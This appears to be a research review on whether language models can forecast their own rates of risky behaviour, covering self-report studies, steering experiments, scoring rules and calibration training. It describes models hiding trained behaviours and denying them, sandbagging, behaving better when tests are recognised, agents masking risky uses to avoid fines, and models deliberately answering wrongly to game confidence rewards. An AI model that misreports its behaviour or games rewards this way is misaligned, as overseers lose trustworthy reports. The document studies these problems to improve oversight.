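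At each stage, the researchers measured how harmful a model's responses were and asked it to rate itself, for example as harmless or harmful. Across 15 versions, self-rated and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79. None of the models saw examples of its own behavior before answering.

This is a different task from the one Blandfort and Pawar set. A model can notice that it has become much more harmful without knowing which situations make it harmful. The 15 versions also fall into three very different groups (original, corrupted and retrained), which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the training may simply have taught the models to describe themselves as misaligned. Their harm score uses the worst of ten responses to each prompt, so a developer couldn't use it as a harm rate for planning.

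The self-ratings were least reliable after retraining, when a developer would most want to trust them. Among the models that had learned wrong trivia answers, retraining reduced measured harm from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while self-rated harm fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Most of the gap came from the two smaller models, since the full-sized one recovered almost completely. A developer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have greatly overestimated how well the retraining worked.

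Models may also have knowledge that they don't normally express. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made nearly 600 variants of one model, each with a known behavior trained into it. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made the variants describe those behaviors. They tested the adapter on 56 models that other researchers had trained to have a hidden behavior and to deny having it.

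An auditing agent using the adapter identified the hidden behavior in 59% of its investigations, compared with 53% for the next best tool. An investigation counts as a success if any of ten guesses is right. In a smaller model, an adapter that changed only one layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. A change that small can't add much knowledge, so the information was probably already in the model.

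The adapter names behaviors but doesn't give their rates, so it can't supply a risk distribution. It could help a developer decide which case types a distribution should include. But it produces many false alarms, especially on the original model, where it often reports behaviors that only the training variants had. In a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), 33% of responses from models that sandbagged mentioned it, as did 16% of responses from models that didn't.

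Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that a model predicts its own answers to single prompts somewhat better than other models predict them (p = 0.021). In one task, a model has to name a particular word of its answer before writing the answer. The researchers chose tasks on which models give very different answers, so general knowledge of AI systems is less useful than in most of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations.

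In principle, a developer could use this skill to forecast risk by asking the agent to predict its behavior in many typical uses and averaging the predictions. Blandfort and Pawar's predictions from the exact items work this way, but reached only 0.24. Knowing the next few words of an answer may not help much in predicting how a long task will end.

### Separate controls for reports and behavior

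Self-reports may be unreliable partly because a model's reports and its behavior depend on different internal features. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern, called a direction, to a model's internal activity. They applied the same directions while the models answered questionnaires about risk and personality and while they played two gambling games. In one game, each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it.

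Directions derived from descriptions of people, such as thrill-seekers, clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed the gambling in none of 40. Directions derived from the model's own choices in the games changed the gambling in all 16 tests but had little effect on the questionnaire answers.

Only directions from explicit instructions to take or avoid risks changed both how cautious a model said it was and how it gambled. Their effect on gambling came mostly from superficial cues, such as words about large quantities. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed these cues, 32% of the effect remained. They also combined two directions to make a model report more caution while taking more risks, or the reverse. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

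The experiment shows that outside interference can change a model's reports and behavior separately. It doesn't show how often the two differ in normal use, and it covers only small models making single decisions. But it weakens one argument for trusting self-reports, because an update that lowers a model's reported risk may have changed only its reports and not its behavior.

The behavior itself seemed to have more than one source. A direction built from choices in one game had only 7% as much effect in the other. These models may have no general level of risk-taking to report. If so, a risk distribution makes sense only for a specified set of uses.

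### Mistakes and lies

Payments can stop a reporter that knows its risk distribution from lying about it, by making the truth more profitable. A reporter that is wrong about its risk already thinks it is telling the truth, so payments can't correct its mistake.

The fines can even make a mistaken agent dishonest. If the coding agent sincerely reports 10% when its risk is 40%, and honestly reports each risky use, it soon fails the frequency test. If it can't become safer, it can stop the fines only by masking risky uses, and it loses nothing by doing so if users bear the harm.

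Incentives can help a mistaken agent by giving it a reason to test itself before it reports, but its knowledge then comes from the tests. A developer can also train a model to predict its own behavior more accurately, though Blandfort and Pawar found that such training also changes that behavior.

Most of the evidence suggests that ordinary models are mistaken rather than lying. When shown the exact items, they can't have misunderstood which situations the question was about, and their answers are stable when researchers repeat the question. Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique from surveys on sensitive topics, in which the model says only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, so it never has to admit to a particular one. Comparing answers for lists with and without the sensitive behavior should reveal any rate the model is hiding. The resulting predictions had a correlation of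 0.00 with actual behavior.

The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A model that privately knew its limits had a reason to decline tasks it would fail, yet most models accepted too many. However, the dollars weren't real, and a few models became more cautious than their stated confidence suggested. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, while its stated chance of success remained well above half. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, but the model may instead have been less confident than it claimed.

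The flattering bias is harder to classify. The models could give higher figures, because they did so for AI agents in general, but nothing indicates that they knew the higher figures applied to them. A developer can remove much of the bias without any payment by asking about agents in general, but the answer does not show whether this agent is unusual.

Shenoy and colleagues studied models that developers had trained to hide a behavior. They extracted information that the models had learned to deny, so ignorance can't explain the denials. Incentives might help with such models, if the models respond to them. Blandfort and Pawar concede that their tests can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, so a developer with only a model's answers usually can't tell which problem the model has.

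### Forecasts from outside the model

The practical solution is to measure a model's behavior instead of asking the model about it. If the coding agent's true risk is 40%, the rate measured over 100 representative uses will typically be within about five percentage points of that, much closer than a self-report that is 19 points too low. Rare risks are harder to measure because a developer may need thousands of test uses to observe a single case.

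The test uses have to be realistic. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write new scenarios from a description of each condition, ran the models on them and used the results as forecasts. This was their most expensive method, but the forecasts had a correlation of only 0.14 with measured behavior. Showing GPT-5.5 the exact test items didn't help. The method worked well on scenarios with blackmail, where the correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.30 for forecasts based on other models' behavior. A developer would do better to replay real past tasks, or to review every use for the first few weeks and count the risky ones.

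A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, and Blandfort and Pawar's controls can't detect this difference. If test results determine how much review an agent gets, an agent that dislikes delay has a reason to be more careful during tests than afterwards.

If direct measurement isn't possible, a developer can forecast a model's behavior from the measured behavior of similar models. In Blandfort and Pawar's data, this forecast was off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for self-reports. It works best for behavior that models share, such as exploiting the exam's points system, where the correlation was 0.89.

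The average of the other models also shows almost no bias, because when every model's forecast is the average of the rest, the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel out across the group. But an unusually risky model still gets a forecast that is too low. A new agent's previous version is the most obvious comparison, since it should share more of the agent's habits. Blandfort and Pawar didn't test this because they excluded other versions of the same model from the average.

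Asking a different model takes fewer resources, but that model may make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of tasks before they started, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs in the finished patch, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a forecast is accurate.

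Records of actual outcomes can at least correct a model's average confidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple statistical adjustment fitted to the outcomes reduced the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to 0.01. The adjustment can't help the model tell good patches from bad ones, because it doesn't change how the patches rank by confidence.

Forecasting an agent's risk distribution from other models' behavior also removes the agent's incentive to lie about it, since its own report no longer affects the developer's plan. But the developer shouldn't then use the frequency test to fine the agent for departing from that forecast. Suppose similar agents have a risk of 20% and this one has a risk of 40%. If it honestly reports every risky use, its record will leave the window after about 67 uses, and the developer will fine it for being riskier than its peers. It could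 avoid the fines by masking half of its risky uses.

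## What training on the reports does to the behaviour

Training a model to describe its own risk can also change that risk. In one experiment, this training made a model much better at predicting its own behaviour, but also shifted that behaviour by 27 percentage points. Training has also led some models to steer their own behaviour. When a single reward covered both their answers and their stated confidence, they learned to give wrong answers, because certain failure is easy to predict.

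### Payments in a prompt and rewards in training

One of the two ways a developer can offer a model a payment is to describe it in the prompt, as Barkan and colleagues did when they told models that solving a task would earn a dollar. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the offer works only if earlier training has made the model respond to such offers.

The developer can instead apply a reward during training, which adjusts the weights to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. The developer doesn't have to describe the reward to the model.

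Neither is quite the payment in Satchidanandan and Dahleh's theorem, which shows that no strategy pays the reporter more than honesty. The theorem predicts the behaviour of a reporter that finds and follows its best strategy, whereas a training algorithm makes many small changes to the model, each based on outputs the model happened to produce. If the coding agent never reports a 40% risk, no reward can make that report more common. Likewise, the agent can't learn a lie it never tries, even if that lie would earn more reward than honesty. When several reports earn the same reward, as with every claim above 32.5% in the coding example, the reward doesn't determine which one the model learns.

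The connection is closer for simple forecasts. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which a model assigns probabilities to several options and the algorithm draws one of them. The reward is c − p, where p is the probability of the drawn option and c is 1 if that option was right and 0 otherwise. Under the basic policy-gradient algorithm, the average update is exactly half the gradient of the Brier score, so training moves the forecast in the direction that improves the score. A developer who knows the right answer can compute this gradient directly and avoid the noise from random draws.

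Reward formulas with the same best response can still leave a model with different errors. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models with a range of reward formulas. Seven of them made honest confidence the only best report. The formulas that penalized overconfidence less than underconfidence tended to produce more overconfident models.

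### Reporters that dislike risk

Standard policy-gradient training maximizes average reward, so it is risk-neutral, but a model responding to an offer in a prompt may not be. Barkan and colleagues attributed one model's caution with contracts to risk aversion. An ordinary scoring rule doesn't make honesty optimal for a risk-averse reporter.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example in which an analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success. The payment is 100 minus 100 times the Brier penalty. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% earns 75 either way, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50%.

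Liu and Saona model a risk-averse reporter with the utility function −e^(−θz), where z is the payment and a larger θ means greater risk aversion. If the coding agent had a θ of 3 and received 1 minus the Brier penalty, it would report a true risk of 10% as about 29%. It would report a true risk of 15% as about 33%, and the developer would reserve a reviewer it didn't need.

If the developer knows θ, it can correct the payment by passing an ordinary proper score through the inverse of the utility function. For a score h between 0 and 1, one such payment is

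−(1/θ) × ln(1 − (1 − e^(−θ)) × h)

This payment also stays between 0 and 1, and its expected utility is highest when the expected score is highest, so reporting honestly is again the best strategy.

A developer is unlikely to know a language model's θ. Liu and Saona show that a rule that works for every θ can do little more than pay one fixed amount if the outcome the reporter called more likely occurs and a smaller one if it doesn't, so the developer learns only whether the risk is above or below 50%. They note that randomizing over fixed prizes gets around this limit. The prompt could describe a single prize and let the score set the probability of winning it. A reporter that prefers winning to losing then has a reason to be honest whatever its attitude to risk, although a language model may not treat a described lottery this way.

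### Fines in a finite training run

Satchidanandan and Dahleh's fines grow without limit, which a training run can't reproduce. An enormous negative reward could cause an update large enough to ruin the model, so developers usually limit the size of updates. Some algorithms also divide rewards by their spread within a group of outputs. If one output gets a fine and the others all get the same reward, a fine of ten then has the same effect as a fine of a million. Tan and colleagues switched this rescaling off.

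A cap on fines is most harmful when there are several reporters. Under the theorem, each participant can assume that the others will avoid strategies that could cost them an infinite amount on average. If fines and the participants' other costs are bounded, no strategy can cost that much, so the assumption excludes no strategies. Honesty would then have to be a dominant strategy in the ordinary sense, which Ieong and colleagues' impossibility result rules out under its conditions on payments and participation.

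With a single reporter, bounded fines can still deter large lies, but small lies are hard to detect in training because episodes are short. Suppose that, in an episode of 100 uses, the coding agent has a true risk of 33%, claims 28% and honestly reports every risky use. If its charge is based on its claim, the lie earns it 0.18 per use, or 18 per episode. The test at the end of the episode allows the reported rate to differ from the claim by 17 points in either direction, so it catches the agent in only about one episode in 180. The fine would have to exceed 3,000 to make the lie unprofitable, but the agent's whole credit for the episode is 500.

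The theorem also applies only to an endless deployment, so it does not limit what a model might gain by lying during a training run.

Strictly proper scoring rules avoid both problems. The Brier score is bounded, and it makes honesty the best policy for a single forecast.

### Forecasts and behavior in the same weights

In economic models, a payment can influence a reporter's forecast and its behaviour separately. A language model produces both from the same weights, so an update that corrects its answer to "How often do you do this?" can also change how often it does it.

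Blandfort and Pawar measured this in four models. They first recorded how often each model answered yes to various kinds of questions about its preferences and conduct. They then fine-tuned each model to state these rates when shown a few example questions of each kind, and tested it on 40 kinds that were not in the training data.

They scored how much more often a model endorses a behavior when endorsing it means saying yes than when it means saying no. This gap varies more between models than the rate of yes answers does, so general knowledge of AI systems is less useful for predicting it.

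| Model | Self-prediction before training | Self-prediction after training | Match with the original behavior after training | Average shift in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The first three numeric columns are correlations, and the last is the average change in the gap. All four models became better at predicting their own behaviour, and Gemma improved with little change in that behaviour.

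Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama's predictions partly describe its behavior before training. The correlations give this mixed support, because Llama's predictions fit its new behavior better than its old behavior, and only Qwen's clearly fit the old behavior better. But a correlation doesn't measure the overall level, so even when it is 0.93, a 27-point shift can matter a lot to a developer deciding how many reviewers to reserve.

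A change in behavior can also account for part of an apparent gain in self-knowledge. On the demographic bias evaluation, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.41. A forecast based only on other models' average behavior also improved by 0.12, because Gemma had become more like them. The remaining gain of 0.29 was specific to Gemma, while the gains for the other three models were between 0.07 and 0.14. Nothing in this training rewarded typical behavior, so Gemma's shift toward the other models was a side effect and not steering.

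### Repeating the measurement

A developer could measure the trained model again and train on the new figures. Blandfort and Pawar define each round as fine-tuning the original model on the latest model's measured behavior. The developer is looking for a fixed point, where the newly trained model's behavior matches the figures in its training data.

Suppose the coding agent has a risk of 40%, and training it to report "40%" lowers its risk to 35%. The developer then trains a fresh copy of the original agent to report "35%". If each five-point change in the reported figure changes the risk by one point, this copy has a risk of 34%. The next copy has a risk of 33.8%, and the rounds settle at a fixed point of 33.75%. If a five-point change in that figure instead changed the risk by more than five points, each round would end further from the fixed point.

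The important factor is therefore how strongly the behavior depends on the training figures, which the size of the first shift doesn't show. Llama's behavior moved by 27 points, but if any figures would have moved it by the same amount, a second round would remove the error. Blandfort and Pawar report results for only one round, which isn't enough to determine how strong the dependence is.

A developer can also avoid the problem by keeping the weights separate. Blandfort and Pawar trained small sets of extra weights and left the original ones unchanged. A developer could load the extra weights only when it wants a forecast and remove them before the agent starts work. Training then can't change the behavior that the forecast describes, and one round is enough. However, the forecaster is in effect a different model from the agent.

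### From one response to a rate

This line of research began with much narrower predictions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models on 30,000 questions about their own responses to particular prompts, such as what the second character would be. GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 33% to 49%.

Binder and colleagues then trained models to predict each other's responses. GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B's responses correctly 32% of the time, while Llama predicted its own 49% of the time. Similarly, GPT-4o predicted its own responses correctly 49% of the time, while Llama predicted them 37% of the time. More training data didn't close the gap. They took this as evidence that a model has information about itself that an outsider can't learn from examples.

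They also found that self-predictions can follow a change in behavior. They fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it anything about its new behavior. On prompts where its behavior had changed, it predicted the new response 35% of the time and the old one 22% of the time. If risk forecasts followed changes in behavior at least this reliably, the fixed-point problem would be less serious.

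Binder and colleagues knew their training shifted behavior slightly, so they trained the rival models on the shifted behavior to keep the comparison fair. They also considered whether training had simply made the models more predictable. When they chose prompts so that responses were equally varied before and after training, the results held.

The ability didn't extend to predicting properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a movie review the model would write. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a user. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for a GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour.

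In 2026 Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training and tested whether it also improved forecasts of rates.

| Model | Accuracy on single responses | Correlation of self-reported and measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% → 74% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34% → 70% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% → 65% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% → 71% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting single responses but hardly better at predicting rates, and training on rates didn't produce broad improvements across the main evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model computes something about its next response while it reads the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report this. No single computation contains a rate over many situations, they suggest, so training can only teach the model to memorize a rate for each kind of question.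 They propose tests, such as comparing the overall rate a model gives when asked once with the average of its separate predictions for each case.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had more success with a related task in *Would this change your answer?*. They trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change how often the models showed a particular behaviour. One such edit renamed the two inputs of a random-number function from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the function's output in 26 of 30 responses before the edit and in 1 of 30 after it.

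Training on thousands of such experiments improved predictions for prompts from a new source and for a different test, in which the researchers planted a hint in the prompt. The improvement was broader than the one Blandfort and Pawar found. The questions do concern rates, but only whether an edit would change them by a large amount. A model could answer all of them correctly and still be unable to report whether its usual rate is 10% or 40%.

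### Labels computed once or recomputed

A training label is the measured behavior that the model learns to predict. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) compared labels computed once with labels updated as the model changed.

Their benchmark has nine tasks, including predicting whether an edit will change an answer, how likely the model is to answer correctly, and how often a given feature will appear in its output. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its code would call one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of five samples did. The researchers convert each result into a skill score. On the tasks that ask for a rate, a skill of zero means the model did no better than it would have by stating its own average rate every time.

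Researchers trained three models with reinforcement learning on questions built from about 100 public datasets. A model received a reward of up to 1 for an accurate prediction and 0.5 for using the right format.

| Model | Average skill on nine tasks | Share of the gain from better predictions | Skill at predicting how often a feature appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 → 0.09 | 45% | −0.12 → −0.01 |
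| Qwen3-8B | 0.11 → 0.12 | 88% | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.08 → 0.13 | 38% | −0.10 → −0.04 |

The rest of each gain came from producing more answers in a readable format. The last column is the closest to a risk distribution. After training, two of the three models still did slightly worse there than a constant guess.

For most tasks, Zeng and colleagues computed the labels once, from the original model. They also tested updating the labels during training, using Llama and the task of predicting how likely an edit is to change an answer. At regular intervals, they ran the partly trained model on a sample of the training prompts and replaced the labels with new ones. They scored each run by how well its predictions ranked edits that changed the answer above edits that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

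With supervised training, in which the model copies example answers, updating the labels lowered the best format's score slightly, from 0.731 to between 0.718 and 0.725. It also lengthened training by 25% to 60%. With reinforcement learning, updating the labels lowered the score from 0.700 to between 0.506 and 0.665. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the behavior changed too little during training for new labels to help.

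This explains why new labels didn't help but not why the scores fell so far. If the behavior had hardly changed, the new labels should have been almost the same as the old ones. The validation data seem to have come from the original model, so a model that correctly learned its new behavior could lose points. Updating the labels made almost no difference on the full benchmark, which measures the trained model's own behavior. The run with updated labels reached an average skill of 0.039, compared with 0.037 for an ordinary single pass through the data.

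Fixed labels can't reward steering, because a model can't improve its score by changing its behaviour. Updated labels change with the behaviour, but each training step still treats them as fixed. Predictable behaviour could then improve the score only indirectly, for example if the developer kept whichever version of the model scored best against new labels. Training rewards steering directly when a single reward covers both the forecast and the behaviour that makes it true or false.

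One of the nine tasks comes close to this. The model proposes an edit that should change its answer, and the researchers test the edit on the current model during training. A model whose answers had become easier to change would score better. But an ordinary policy-gradient update gives credit only to the text of the proposal, so any such change would be accidental. A developer could check for it by testing the trained model's edits on the original model.

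### One reward for the answer and the confidence

In training for calibrated confidence, the model answers a question and states its confidence, and a single reward depends on both. If the answer is uncertain, the model can improve its calibration by forecasting more accurately or by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward formula that removes the incentive to fail. The model earns 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. If it has a probability p of being right and reports p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

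On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts, a model trained with the formula reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for correctness. The typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six datasets outside the training data, the average gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

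*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at almost the same reward by averaging over confidence thresholds. At a threshold of 80%, for example, a correct answer could score 1, a wrong answer −4 and declining to answer 0, so the model should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. Averaging suitably scaled rewards over every threshold gives a strictly proper scoring rule. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes how rewarding a model only for correctness encourages it to guess when it is unsure, which is the problem all these methods address.

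If the penalty on the reported confidence is too large relative to the reward for a correct answer, the model can get more reward by answering wrongly. For a model that answers correctly with probability p and reports p as its confidence, a Brier penalty with a weight of 2 gives an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero, so the model does better by failing on any question it has less than an even chance of answering correctly. With an unbounded logarithmic penalty of weight 1, failing is better whenever p is below about 65%.

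Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they observed it in training. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed two source texts per question.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness, Brier weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
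| Correctness, Brier weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness, logarithmic weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The relative losses are largest on hard questions, as expected from the incentive. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. This is steering, although the model produces the forecast and the behavior together rather than acting to match an earlier claim.

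Knowing the incentives wasn't enough to predict exactly how much steering would occur. With a Brier weight of 2, accuracy hardly changed on one set of math problems, including hard ones that the model solved only 32% of the time. On another set, accuracy fell to zero, even on easy problems that a model rewarded only for correctness solved 53% of the time. Tan and colleagues leave it to future work to explain when this happens. They found no steering when they reduced the weight of the logarithmic penalty to about 0.19, and suggest also keeping the stated confidence slightly away from 0 and 1.

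The same balance matters for the coding agent if one reward covers both its forecasts and its work. If the fixed penalty for each risky use is smaller than the Brier weight, an agent that reports honestly can sometimes reduce its expected loss by becoming riskier. Suppose the developer sets the Brier weight to 30, to discourage exaggeration near the approval threshold, and the penalty to 10. An honest agent with a risk of 40% has an expected loss of 11.2, but it can reduce that loss to 10 by making every use risky and saying so.

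Gradual training might not lead the agent to touch the password code every time. At a risk of 40%, a small reduction in risk lowers the expected loss. A small increase lowers it only when the risk is already above two thirds. But the agent could find the habit by chance, because it is simple. Raising the penalty for a risky use to 30 would remove the incentive to increase risk, whatever its current level.
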